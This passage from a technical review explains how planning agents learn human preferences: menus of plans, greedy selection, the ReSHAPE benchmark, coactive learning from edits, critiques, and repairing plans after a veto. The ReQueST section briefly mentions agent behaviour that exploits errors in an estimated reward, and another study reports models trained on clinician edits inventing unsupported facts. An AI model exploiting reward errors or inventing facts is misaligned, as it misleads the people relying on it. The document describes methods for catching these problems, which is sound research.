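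Errors also reduce the value of long menus. If the manager never makes mistakes, adding the compromise plan to the fast and cheap plans leaves the menu's value at 10. If she picks each of the two wrong plans with probability 0.2, the three-plan menu is worth 7.8.

When every wrong option has the same small chance of being picked, a slightly weaker form of the equivalence holds. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the best menu of at most k plans is still the best question with at most k plans. The result is for at most k plans rather than exactly k because a shorter menu can now be better than a longer one.

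It is more realistic to assume that people confuse plans they like almost equally and rarely confuse a very good plan with a very bad one. The logistic model captures this:

$$P(p \mid S, w) = \frac{e^{\gamma u(p;w)}}{\sum_{q \in S} e^{\gamma u(q;w)}}$$

A larger γ means fewer mistakes. Under this model, the best menu and the best question can be different, but Viappiani and Boutilier bounded the difference in their value. With two plans, mistakes reduce utility by at most about 0.279/γ on average, because large mistakes are rare and small ones lose little. The best two-plan menu falls short of the best two-plan question by no more than that amount.

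Under the logistic model, the manager who chooses wrongly 20% of the time between plans 8 points apart has a γ of about 0.17. A manager with that γ can lose at most about 1.61 points on average from errors. This manager loses 1.6, which is close to the worst case.

The limit grows with the number of options. In a simulation with 187 student flats and logistic errors, Viappiani and Boutilier found that the value of their best-performing menus peaked at eight flats and then slowly declined.

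### Building a menu without checking every one

A decision problem with ten states and three actions in each has 59,049 policies that assign one action to each state, and about 1.7 billion pairs of such policies. Checking every menu is infeasible for much larger problems. The equivalence theorem already saves some work, because the agent can value a menu by considering only the plans on it, whereas to value a question it must find the best of all plans after every possible answer.

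A greedy algorithm saves much more. It starts with the best single plan, then repeatedly adds whichever plan raises the expected utility of selection most. If people choose without error, the resulting menu of k plans is worth at least

$$1 - \left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{k}$$

of the best possible value. That is 75% for two plans, about 70% for three, and never less than 63%. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a plan never adds more to a menu after other plans have joined it than it would have added before.

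In the example, the greedy algorithm starts with the compromise plan and adds either the fast plan or the cheap one. This pair has a value of 8.5, which is 85% of the best pair's value. Allowing the algorithm to add a third plan raises the value to 10, equal to that of the best pair.

The guarantee applies to the menu's total value, so it can be weak when all the plans are decent. If every value in the example were 100 points higher, the best pair would be worth 110 and the guaranteed value would be only 82.5, less than the 107 that the compromise alone is worth. The greedy pair would still be worth 108.5.

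Errors in people's choices weaken the guarantee further. When people who err are equally likely to pick any wrong option, adding a plan can lower a menu's value, so Viappiani and Boutilier use a randomised greedy algorithm that guarantees about 37% of the best value on average. For logistic errors, they build the menu as if people made no mistakes. This menu is guaranteed the original fraction of the best value, minus an allowance for the value lost to errors.

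The greedy menus did much better than their guarantees in a test where simulated users who made no errors chose between pairs of student flats. They performed almost as well as the optimal menus, and the system typically found the best flat after 10 to 15 questions.

Vendrov and colleagues designed a method to handle millions of items. It temporarily lets each item's attributes take any value, adjusts them step by step to make the question more valuable, and then substitutes the nearest real items. They also proposed comparisons that specify only a few attributes, because comparing complete items can be tiring, especially by voice. A depot manager might similarly find it easier to compare "fewer vans at night" with "fewer late parcels" than to read two timetables for 1,000 parcels.

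### Menus of policies

Instead of showing plans, an agent could ask the manager whether she cares more about speed or cost. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) proved in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* that no question with exactly k possible answers is worth more than the best one of the form "which of these k decisions do you prefer?" The reason is much the same as in Viappiani and Boutilier's proof. A question with k answers leads the agent to at most k different decisions, so the agent might as well show the person those decisions and let them choose.

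Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, applied this to reinforcement learning. Their robot doesn't know its operator's reward function and may ask one question before it plans. If the question asks the operator to choose the best of k alternatives, the robot loses nothing by considering only questions whose alternatives are policies. Their method for finding a nearly optimal set of policies to offer is, by their account, more efficient than Viappiani and Boutilier's.

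Showing single decisions is harder to justify when the agent can ask more than once. Suppose the scheduler has four plans and doesn't know how the manager ranks them. It can always find her favourite in two questions by splitting the plans into two pairs, asking which pair contains her favourite, and then asking which plan in that pair she prefers. If each question must instead compare one plan with one other, two questions leave at least two possible favourites.

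When the agent knows all the objectives but not how much each matters to the person, it can learn this by asking the person to compare policies. Shao, Cohen and colleagues showed in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023) that the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. Because a whole policy is hard to inspect, they also devised a version in which the person compares two small sets of example trajectories, or step-by-step records of what would happen.

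*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that chooses its menus by expected utility of selection. Its users are people whom an automated system has turned down, for example for a loan, and its plans are sequences of steps that would reverse the decision. A standard system might advise an applicant to cut monthly spending even when most of it goes on treatment for a serious illness, which the lender's profile would not show.

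The agent, called PEAR, uses reinforcement learning and tree search to find a pool of plans that would work. It shows the person two to four of them and uses their choice to update its estimate of how hard each step is for them. It then moves to the situation that would follow the first step of the chosen plan and offers another choice from there, so it also learns about preferences at later stages. The order of the steps can affect how hard they are. For example, a degree may make a better-paid job easier to get. De Toni and colleagues report that, after only a few questions, PEAR's plans require up to 50% less effort from users than plans from methods that treat all users alike.

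### Judging behaviour before anyone carries it out

Viappiani and Boutilier also found that a menu never needs to include impossible options if people choose without error, because some menu of real ones is always at least as informative. This holds when the agent asks one question and then decides. An agent learning a general reward function does have a reason to show imaginary behaviour, because it has to learn which situations are dangerous, preferably without entering them.

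*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for this called ReQueST. The agent first trains a model on recorded experience to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions. It then works in three steps.

1. It uses the model to make up short sequences of behaviour that the person's judgement should make most informative. The exact value of information would be too expensive to compute, so the agent uses stand-ins. It looks, for example, for behaviour on which its current estimates of the reward disagree, or behaviour to which it currently assigns a very high reward.
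2. The person labels what happens in these sequences, for example as good or unsafe.
3. The agent retrains its reward estimate on the labels and makes up new sequences.

The agent acts in the real environment only after this training. Behaviour with a very high estimated reward is worth showing because it may exploit an error in the estimate, which the person can then correct before the agent acts on it. A van scheduler of this kind might generate a hypothetical night on which every van drives past the school and show it to the manager to judge.

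Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing video game. The learned rewards transferred to new starting conditions better than those from earlier methods, and the agent learned to recognise unsafe states. The agent's safety depends on the predictive model, because a person cannot object to a danger that the model doesn't show.

### Showing plans against asking about preferences

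A language-model agent usually starts from a written request, without a list of what the person might want. It turns the request into a specification, and a planner looks for a plan that satisfies it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, studied how an agent should revise the specification before planning begins.

People often state requirements that they would relax in exchange for something else. A traveller may ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but be happy with 3.3 if meals cost under $30 on average. No planner that follows the original specification can suggest those cheaper, lower-rated restaurants. In the ReSHAPE task, the agent talks with the user and returns a revised specification, which can include such exceptions. A separate planner, which has no contact with the user, then has to find a plan.

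The user is a program with a hidden profile of six preferences, which together determine the utility of every complete plan. The user accepts any plan that meets the request's one non-negotiable condition and has a utility at most 0.05 below that of the best plan the original request allows. A language model puts the verdicts into words without revealing any numbers. The agent has a budget of ten units, and each question the user answers or plan the user judges uses one. Looking through the options and checking plans against the specification use none.

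Zhang and colleagues score a revised specification on recall and precision. Recall is the share of acceptable plans that the specification admits, and precision is the share of admitted plans that are acceptable. Both measures give less weight to borderline plans. F1, their harmonic mean, ranges from 0 to 100. Zhang and colleagues also record how often the planner delivers a plan that the user accepts.

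Zhang and colleagues adapted existing benchmarks into 88 travel tasks and 87 shopping tasks, each with one trade-off that the user would accept but has not mentioned. On the travel tasks, the planner delivered an acceptable plan 12% of the time from the original specification and 55% once they added the correct trade-off. Dropping all the stated preferences lowered the figure to 8%. On the shopping tasks, adding the trade-off raised acceptance from 26% to 38%, or from 22% to 57% with a different planner.

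Zhang and colleagues kept a task only if its hidden trade-off made a noticeably better plan possible. These gains therefore show how much such a trade-off can matter, but they don't measure how often real requests contain one.

They then tested 14 agent systems on the travel tasks and 8 on the shopping tasks. Each system combined a language model with software that lets it use tools, and could use its budget in any way. On the travel tasks, the resulting plans were acceptable between 10% and 47% of the time. No system's specifications admitted more than 32% of the acceptable plans, compared with 54% for the specification with the correct trade-off. Three-quarters of the systems' actions were asking questions or checking plans without the user, and only about a tenth were showing plans to the user.

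Systems that showed more plans from outside the request also admitted more acceptable plans, but this might be because stronger models do both. Zhang and colleagues therefore restricted a single model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to one kind of interaction at a time on the travel tasks.

| What the agent does | F1 | Precision | Recall | Plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about preferences | 5.3 | 14.7 | 9.6 | 22% |
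| Checks plans itself, without the user | 3.5 | 6.9 | 22.9 | 19% |
| Shows one plan outside the specification at a time | 15.0 | 14.2 | 43.6 | 35% |
| Guesses a trade-off and tests it with two plans | 12.3 | 14.6 | 28.6 | 26% |
| Original specification | 0.7 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 12% |
| Correct trade-off added | 21.5 | 26.5 | 53.8 | 55% |

The scores are averages over the 88 tasks. With a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two methods that showed plans scored 13.8 and 12.1 on F1, while the other two scored 2.6 and 5.1.

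In one task, two people want a three-day trip to Savannah for at most $1,400, with restaurants that list no more than two cuisines on average. The user cares little about the number of cuisines and a great deal about the price of meals. There are 7.4 million possible plans, of which 51,915 are acceptable, but the original specification allows only 20. The agent that could only ask questions asked every question it was allowed and changed nothing. One answer was that the user preferred fewer cuisines, which was true but unhelpful.

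The agent that showed single plans offered ten plans that broke the stated rules. The user accepted one whose restaurants averaged three cuisines and another that was $6 over budget. The agent then loosened those two limits further and reached a specification that allowed 47,420 plans, 41% of which were acceptable. It never inferred that cheap meals were the reason.

The comparison puts questions at a disadvantage because the agent in ReSHAPE can ask only which direction the user prefers on one attribute, or whether that attribute matters. It isn't allowed to ask "would you accept more cuisines if the meals were cheaper?" The results therefore favour showing plans over this narrow kind of question. A well-chosen question about a trade-off might do much better, though finding the right trade-off would still be difficult. Even when Zhang and colleagues told the agent to guess trade-offs and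 test them, it wrote a meaningful one into its final specification in only 28 of the 88 tasks.

### When admitting more plans stops helping

Showing plans from outside the request helped most at the beginning. When Zhang and colleagues ran the planner on each method's specification after every unit of budget, acceptance rose over the first few units and then levelled off, although recall kept rising. The planner delivers only one plan, so once the specification admits enough acceptable plans, further ones add little, and the planner may deliver one of the unacceptable plans admitted along with them. The agent that showed single plans ended with recall not far below that of the correct trade-off but only about half the precision, and the user accepted its plans 20 percentage points less often.

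Zhang and colleagues suggest using early feedback on plans outside the request and later feedback to rule out what the user would reject. Showing plans is not enough by itself. When Gemini 3.6 Flash could choose its own actions, it produced acceptable plans 31% to 36% of the time. Restricting it to showing single plans nearly doubled its F1, but its plans were still acceptable 35% of the time.

As a check on the simulated user, 20 people each judged six travel tasks on behalf of a described traveller. They chose between a plan that met the request and one that only a revised request would allow. The majority choice matched the simulated user's in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the vote was tied in the other. Individual choices matched 76% of the time, which is as high as any fixed answer to each scenario could score given how much the participants disagreed. These results support the simulated user's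 verdicts on finished plans, but they are weaker evidence about how a person would respond over ten rounds of questions and proposals for their own trip.

The simulated user also judges every plan without error, and each task has only one hidden trade-off, between two attributes of the same kind of option. A real traveller might accept a worse hotel for a better flight and a longer drive for a better hotel, and these trade-offs could interact.

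Another limit is the assumption that the user's preferences are fixed from the start. Viappiani and Boutilier make the same assumption for convenience, while acknowledging that people often construct preferences as they decide. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption and simulated users whose intentions become more concrete as a language model shows them options. They found, according to Zhang and colleagues, that asking fails when users do not yet know what they want. Such users cannot give a settled answer, but they can still react to an option.

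## Learning from a critique

If the depot manager rejects schedule A without comment, the scheduler can infer only that she dislikes something about it. It would learn more if she chose between schedules, labelled one step, corrected the schedule or gave a reason. Each kind of feedback requires a different learning method, and some methods change only the plan while others change the reward used to generate it.

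### Choosing among plans

An agent can treat a choice as evidence about the person's reward. It starts with a probability for each reward the person might have, multiplies it by the probability that someone with that reward would have made the same choice, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The logistic model of mistaken choices can supply the probability of the choice. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) describes the Bradley-Terry model, which is the version for choosing between two recorded stretches of behaviour. The value of each stretch is the sum of the rewards for its steps. If the reward is a neural network, training adjusts it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

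Suppose the new manager is equally likely to want speed or low cost, and picks wrongly between the fast and cheap schedules 20% of the time. If she picks the fast one, the probability that she wants speed rises from 50% to 80%. If she had instead picked it over the compromise, the probability would have risen to only about 68%, because those two schedules are closer in value and easier to confuse.

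A person comparing two stretches of behaviour gives only an overall preference. This doesn't show which parts mattered, so learning a detailed reward this way can take hundreds of comparisons.

### Labelling steps good or bad

Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, let people comment on single steps. Their agent alternates between practice and critique. In a critique session, the user watches a recording of the agent's current behaviour, scrolls back and forth, and marks any available action in any state as good or bad. The agent then looks for the policy settings θ that maximise

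$$J_\lambda(\theta, C, T) = \lambda\, U(\theta, T) - (1-\lambda)\, L(\theta, C)$$

U estimates the policy's expected reward from the practice data T. L is a loss that measures how much the policy disagrees with the critiques C. The agent ignores the critiques when λ is 1 and its practice data when λ is 0.

Users label only a few actions, so an action without a label may still be a good one. In their experiments, Judah and colleagues assumed that labels are correct and that each unlabelled action has an even chance of being acceptable. The loss is then, apart from a constant,

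$$L(\theta, C) = -\sum_i \log\left(1 + \pi_\theta(c_i^+) - \pi_\theta(c_i^-)\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta(c_i^+)$ is the probability that the policy picks an action labelled good in state i, and $\pi_\theta(c_i^-)$ the probability that it picks one labelled bad. Suppose these are 0.2 and 0.5, so the term in brackets is 0.7. Moving all the probability from the bad action to unlabelled ones raises the term to 1.2, and moving it to the good action raises it to 1.7. A person can therefore improve the policy by marking a mistake without knowing the right move.

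Ten people used the system to teach battle tactics in a strategy game with five units on each side. Each person spent 30 minutes teaching a version that learned only from critiques and 60 minutes teaching another that also practised. A positive score means that the agent's side won, and the size of the score is the winning units' remaining health.

| Score reached | Critiques only | Critiques and practice |
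|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 users | 9 of 10 |
| 50 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 80 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 100 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Without any critiques, the agent scored about −7 on one map and 12 on the other after 500 practice battles. Nearly all the users comfortably beat those scores, but adding practice to their critiques seemed to make their results worse. Judah and colleagues suggest that this was partly because users had to wait three to seven minutes for each practice session to end. Most gave the critiques-only version nearly twice as much advice. Practice also sometimes produced poor policies that appeared to ignore the user's advice, which frustrated users.

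Longer practice helped in simulations that reused the labels from four users. One user's 115 labels produced a score of −96 without practice and 93 after 100 practice battles. Another user's 33 labels produced a score of 160 without any practice, so the amount of advice matters less than its quality.

The method is limited for a negotiable agent because the labels help it find a policy that scores well but can't correct the reward itself. The method tries 11 values of λ and keeps the policy that earns the most reward when run. If the depot manager marked every trip past the school as bad, a scheduler that judged its policies by on-time deliveries would tend to settle on a λ that gave her labels little or no weight.

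In Cui and Niekum's ARC algorithm (2018), the robot chooses a stretch of behaviour to show, the person divides it into good and bad segments, and the robot infers the reward from these labels. As *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes, the person only has to recognise good behaviour, not demonstrate it. Choosing what to show is slow, though, because the robot has to consider how the person might divide each stretch. Even an eight-step path has 256 possible patterns of good and bad steps. In a test on small grids, ARC learned more from each query than the 2019 paper's method but took much longer to run.

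### Returning a slightly better plan

A person who edits a plan shows the agent what to change and in which direction. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studies agents that learn from such corrections, even when the corrected plan is far from the best possible.

Their agent describes each plan p by a list of numbers φ(p), its features, and scores it by a weighted sum of them. In round t, it proposes the plan $p_t$ that scores highest under its current weights $w_t$. The person returns an improved plan $\bar{p}_t$, and the agent adds the difference in features to its weights:

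$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(\bar{p}_t) - \phi(p_t)$$

If the person's plan is quieter than the agent's, the weight on quiet goes up. If it also saves less time, the weight on time saved goes down.

Let U be the person's true utility and $p_t^*$ the best plan available in that round. Shivaswamy and Joachims describe the quality of the corrections by

$$U(\bar{p}_t) - U(p_t) \ge \alpha\left(U(p_t^*) - U(p_t)\right) - \xi_t$$

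With α at 0.3, if the best plan is worth 10 points more than the agent's, the correction should gain at least 3. The slack $\xi_t$ covers any shortfall, including corrections that make the plan worse. The average regret over T rounds is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where R is the greatest length a feature vector can have and $w_*$ is the person's true weights. If there is no slack, four times as many rounds halve the bound. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

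The bound follows from how slowly the agent's weights can grow. The agent always proposes the plan that scores highest under its current weights, so a correction never has a positive component along those weights. After T rounds, the length of the weights is therefore at most $2R\sqrt{T}$. Each real improvement the person makes also moves the weights towards the true ones. If the improvements stayed large, the weights would outgrow this limit, so the improvements must shrink on average, which means that the agent's proposals are getting closer to the best plan.

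The person doesn't need to know the best plan, and the agent doesn't need to know α. But the person's true weights must stay fixed, and the corrections must, on the whole, improve the plans. If the person keeps repeating the same mistaken correction, the slack doesn't average out, and some regret can remain however long the exchange lasts.

Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students' Google searches to check whether corrections tend to be improvements. For each search, they built a corrected ranking by moving the results the student had clicked to the top. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, according to human assessors' ratings, and most of the others hadn't changed. This is good evidence for search results, but correcting a delivery schedule requires someone to foresee what the change will do, while a click only requires them to judge a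 page.

The bound also requires that the person's utility depend only on features the agent already records. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) addresses this by adding critiques to coactive learning, so the agent can learn missing features as well as weights.

### How far one correction should move the weights

Suppose an agent scores plans by time saved and quiet, with weights of (1, 0), so only time saved affects the score. It proposes a plan with features (10, 2), and the person returns one with features (8, 7). The difference is (−2, 5). Adding the full difference to the weights gives (−1, 5), while adding a fifth of it gives (0.6, 1.0).

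| Plan | Features | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (−1, 5) | Score at (0.6, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's proposal | (10, 2) | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Person's correction | (8, 7) | 8 | 27 | 11.8 |
| Very quiet plan | (0, 8) | 0 | 40 | 8 |

After the full step, the agent treats saving time as bad and proposes the very quiet plan, which saves none. After the smaller step, it ranks the person's own plan highest. Any step between about 0.07 and 0.38 would have this result. Below that range, the agent would still rank its original proposal highest, and above it, the agent would rank the very quiet plan highest.

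The agent can recover from the full step. If the person rejects the very quiet plan and returns (8, 7) again, the agent adds (8, −1) and reaches weights of (7, 4), under which the person's plan scores highest, with 84 points against 78 and 32. The bound on average regret allows for such overshooting. The person sees the one absurd proposal before anyone acts on it, but proposals that seemed to ignore an earlier critique frustrated Judah and colleagues' users.

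Step size matters here because the agent starts from a designer's reward, and the size of the step determines how much one correction counts against that reward. Shivaswamy and Joachims start all the weights at zero, in which case a smaller step shrinks every weight in proportion and leaves the choice of plan unchanged.

Passive-aggressive updates choose the step size for each correction, moving the weights only as far as that correction requires. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) compared them with the simple update for experts who can make only small, local improvements, and measured how much effort each method required of the expert. The simple update worked well in its tests, and the passive-aggressive updates did not do significantly better.

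### Edits to a language model's drafts

People who use a language model to draft an email or a report often edit the result, which corrects the model without anyone having to ask them for feedback. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) train a model on pairs of drafts and edited versions, treating the edited version as preferred. In the usual method, the model writes both texts and a person chooses the better one. An edit can contain something the model would rarely have written, much as schedule D was not on the depot's first menu.

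Tucker and colleagues extended the regret bound to models that aren't weighted sums. The slack term stays the same, but the rest of the bound now depends on how well the model learns to rank pairs of texts, and no formula guarantees that a neural network will do this well. In experiments with models of 124 million to 13 billion parameters, their method learned faster than the usual one, even when the feedback was weak or noisy. The tasks were writing positive film reviews, summarising posts and acting as a helpful and harmless assistant. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses edits as examples to imitate and as a source of reward, as well as preferences.

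### Asking for more or less of something

Someone who can't edit a plan may still be able to say "more softly" or "smaller steps". Guan and colleagues' agent shows one behaviour at a time, and the user asks for more or less of a named attribute.

One of the two versions of this system first learns from ranked recordings to score how strongly a behaviour shows each attribute. It then learns a reward that favours behaviour close to any given set of target scores. When the user asks for more or less of an attribute, the system adjusts its target by binary search, halving the remaining range with each answer. If an attribute has eight distinguishable levels, three answers are enough to find the right one.

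The other version learns a reward for making the smallest noticeable change in the requested direction while leaving other attributes alone. It sets no target scores and can handle more attributes, but large changes take many rounds.

Guan and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated tasks, with 20 target behaviours for each. On a lane-changing task, successful trials with the attribute methods took 3 to 7 pieces of feedback on average, while learning from comparisons took about 162. On a task with a simulated snake, learning from comparisons reached the target in 1 of 20 trials, while the attribute methods succeeded in 55% to 85%.

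These figures leave out the work of teaching the attributes, which took about 200 labelled recordings for two of them. Later users can reuse that work, but only if the designers named the attribute they want. Both versions also had trouble near the extremes. In one trial, the system slightly raised its target for step size, but the walker's steps did not get longer, so the search stalled.

### Giving a reason

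Even a preference between two single actions can be ambiguous. If a person tells a robot that turning left and going straight are equally good, both may be safe or both may lead into water. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Your Agent*, remove this ambiguity by asking for a reason with each preference, namely whether at least one of the two actions would be fatal.

Kazantzidis and colleagues' agent, JPAL-HA, asks a human about an action before taking it, and asks more often in unfamiliar states. After a warning, it also asks about other possible actions, which helps it learn which are dangerous and perhaps find a safer one. It fits its policy directly to the answers instead of learning a reward first, because an agent that then maximised this reward by trial and error would keep trying unsafe actions.

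In 1,000 simulated runs on a small island, the agent died about 7 times per 100 runs with preferences alone, 4 times with reasons, and 2 times with reasons and extra questions about other actions. Ordinary trial-and-error learning led to at least 20 deaths in every run. Adding only reasons raised the number of questions before acting from 26 to 31 per run, and adding the extra questions brought it back to 26 because the agent learned faster. Eight people also trained a real robot in about five minutes each. These results come from one tiny map where the only possible reason was danger.

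A reason can also state what the person hopes to achieve. *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) describes a driver whose satnav suggests road X because it is shorter. She prefers road Y, which has a view of a canyon in clear weather. If she only says "take Y from here", the satnav takes Y and switches back to X at the first opportunity. If she adds that she hopes to see the canyon, it can stay on Y as far as the canyon and then switch. It can also estimate how much she values the view, since she chose Y despite the risk of rain.

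### How much advice an agent needs

Benavent and Zanuttini's agent has an accurate model of its environment but not the exact reward. It keeps a set of possible rewards and follows the policy with the lowest worst-case regret over that set. Each piece of advice removes the rewards that contradict it, whereas the update for choices only makes such rewards less probable. A single piece of wrong advice could therefore permanently rule out the true reward.

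The simulated users in their experiments never gave wrong advice. Some named the best action in a state, and others also named the outcome they hoped for. They either gave all their advice on the agent's first policy at once, or gave one piece, waited for a new policy and then commented on that.

On randomly generated problems with 20 to 50 states, fewer than ten pieces of action advice given one at a time led to better policies than 8 to 24 pieces (17 on average) given together. Advice given one piece at a time addresses the mistakes that remain after each revision, while items in a large batch may repeat what earlier ones already implied. Naming the desired outcome helped a lot when users gave all their advice at once, but made little difference when they gave it one piece at a time.

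In grid tasks, where the agent had to walk to a goal, continued interaction had an even larger advantage. Naming outcomes added almost no benefit, because the desired outcome of a step was nearly always the next square towards the goal, which the agent could have guessed.

The result was different on a diamond-shaped network in which many equally short routes led to the goal, each through one state of unknown reward. Giving advice one piece at a time did badly there, while a single batch with outcomes did very well. Benavent and Zanuttini explain that their rules for choosing the next piece of advice rarely picked anything beyond the route the agent was already taking. Continued interaction is therefore worthwhile only if it sometimes covers alternatives the agent isn't considering, which is also a reason to show varied plans.

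Questions about the size of individual rewards reduced the agent's worst-case regret fastest, but advice on actions reduced its regret under the user's actual reward much more.

### A stated reward as evidence of what someone expects

People who write a reward function usually expect the agent to behave in a certain way. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, propose that the agent use the stated reward to infer these expectations, and then try to meet them even if that means earning less reward.

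In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, a robot can press either of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can do nothing further in either state. The supervisor wants the safe state but has the switches confused, so any reward that looks right to her favours the switch that leads to the unsafe state, and any reward that would work looks wrong to her. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward for the agent to recover, though Inverse Reward Design tries to recover one.

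The example depends on the supervisor rewarding actions. She cannot reward the safe state itself, because the robot takes no action after reaching it. If she could, her confusion would do no harm, since the robot knows which switch leads there. The problem arises when people reward the actions they believe will work.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's method assumes that the agent knows what the person believes about the world, and that the person expects the agent to plan optimally.

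1. The agent works out every policy that would be optimal for the stated reward if the person's beliefs were true.
2. States that all of these policies visit might be goals. States that none of them visits might be forbidden.
3. Using its own, correct model, the agent looks for a policy that visits every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state.
4. If there is no such policy, it asks about the states that cause the conflict, for example "do I need to avoid this?", and tries again.

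Suppose the depot manager rewards punctual parcels and expects the vans to take the ring road because she wrongly believes it is the fastest route. The scheduler finds that no schedule she would consider optimal passes the school, so it avoids the school road if it can and asks her if it can't. This protects the pupils' sleep even though neither she nor the scheduler has taken noise into account. But if she knew that the fastest road ran past the school and forgot about the pupils, the method would treat that road as acceptable. And if she wouldn't have minded vans passing the school, avoiding it means 15 fewer parcels arrive on time, for no benefit.

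On five kinds of grid puzzle, the method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, with the most on grids of 121 squares. Even the slowest puzzles took under four minutes on average. A simplified version of Inverse Reward Design, which asked no questions and planned in under a second, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations per puzzle on average. Mechergui and Sreedharan's method is guaranteed to violate none if its assumptions hold. Outside a grid, the hardest assumption to meet is that the person's beliefs are known, although there are methods for learning them.

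### What a veto is about

The confused supervisor shows why a veto is hard to interpret. When the depot manager rejects schedule A, she may disagree with its goal, object to a side effect, or be mistaken about the facts. Or the scheduler may be mistaken.

| Why she vetoes schedule A | What the scheduler should change |
|---|---|
| She cares less about punctuality than the reward does | The weights in the reward |
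| The vans will wake the pupils | The specification, by adding noise or closing the road at night |
| She thinks the ring road is faster, but it isn't | Nothing yet: it should show her the travel times and ask again |
| She knows that a bridge on the route has closed | Its map of the roads, leaving the reward alone |

Most of the methods above assume one of these causes in advance. Coactive learning, for instance, always changes the weights. In the example with time saved and quiet, suppose the person returned the slower plan only because a bridge on the faster route was closed. With a step of 0.2, the agent would keep choosing the slower plan after the bridge reopened. It would lose 2 points of time saved in every round in exchange for quiet the person had not asked for.

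The agent can ask the manager why she objects, or it can propose another plan to help distinguish between the possible reasons. If she accepts vans on the school road during the school holidays, she was probably worried about the pupils. If she still objects, a closed bridge or a wrong belief about travel times becomes a more likely explanation. An extra question takes some of her time, but a wrong guess can affect every later schedule.

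People often correct an agent based on facts it doesn't have. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 edited medical notes. A language model had drafted the notes from doctors' conversations with patients, and clinicians had then edited them. The researchers estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input doesn't support. The clinician may have examined the patient or spoken to a colleague. A model trained to reproduce such changes learns to invent plausible facts.

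To test a remedy, Jeong and colleagues split each edit into its smallest separate changes. Before training, they undid the changes that the model's input didn't support or that reflected one clinician's personal style. Real edits aren't public, so they simulated them by having a language model revise drafted hospital summaries to match the ones clinicians had written. Training on all the edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' but added unsupported content. Training on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement and largely avoided adding unsupported content.

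Filtering suits a model that learns from thousands of old edits and can't question the people who made them. A scheduler that is still talking to its manager can ask what she knows, add the closed bridge to its map, and plan again with the same reward, which is better than discarding her correction.

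## Revising the plan

After the depot manager wrote "no vans by the school at night", the scheduler needed a schedule that met the new specification. It could plan from scratch, or it could repair schedule A by changing only the rounds that used the closed road.

### Planning afresh or repairing the old plan

Planning afresh finds the best plan for the new specification, but it may change parts of the old plan that the person had approved. Suppose the depot runs 60 rounds, 40 of which pass the school at night. Schedule D delivers 955 parcels on time, the most possible with the road closed, but it moves parcels between vans and so changes all 60 rounds. A repaired version of A changes only the 40 and delivers 945. The scheduler can take the disruption into account by choosing the plan p that maximises

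$$V(p) - \lambda\, d(p, p_{\text{old}})$$

where d counts the changed rounds and λ is the cost of each change, measured in parcels. D scores 955 − 60λ and the repaired schedule scores 945 − 40λ, so the repair is better if a changed round costs more than half a parcel. That cost includes the manager's time, because she has to check every round that changed.

She could also tell the scheduler to keep certain rounds unchanged, as the Mars rover scientists did with activities they wanted to keep. The scheduler can treat each request as a constraint, but too many constraints may leave no possible schedule. Keeping an approved part can also be a mistake if it depended on something that has changed. For example, an evening round that hands parcels to a night van outside the school is useless once the van takes another route.

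In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) let language-model agents choose between the two kinds of revision while working on live websites. Each agent wrote a list of subgoals and tried to complete them in order. If it repeatedly failed at one, it could continue from the last completed subgoal or discard the plan and write a new one. It could revise only once per task.

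The researchers compared the agents' plans for 104 tasks with human plans they had derived from expert annotations. Some agents wrote plans in ordinary language and others in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal language for describing planning problems. The table shows what happened to the steps in the human plans, as percentages.

| Human step | Ordinary language, before | Ordinary language, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
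|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched perfectly | 60.6 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 59.0 |
| Split into finer steps | 29.5 | 33.8 | 22.7 | 19.6 |
| Partly covered | 5.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Missing | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 14.5 |

Although the revised plans were less like the human ones, the agents completed a larger share of their subgoals and succeeded at more tasks. Splitting a plan into easier steps could by itself raise the share of subgoals completed, but not the number of tasks that succeed. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that plans written after exploring a site are easier to carry out.

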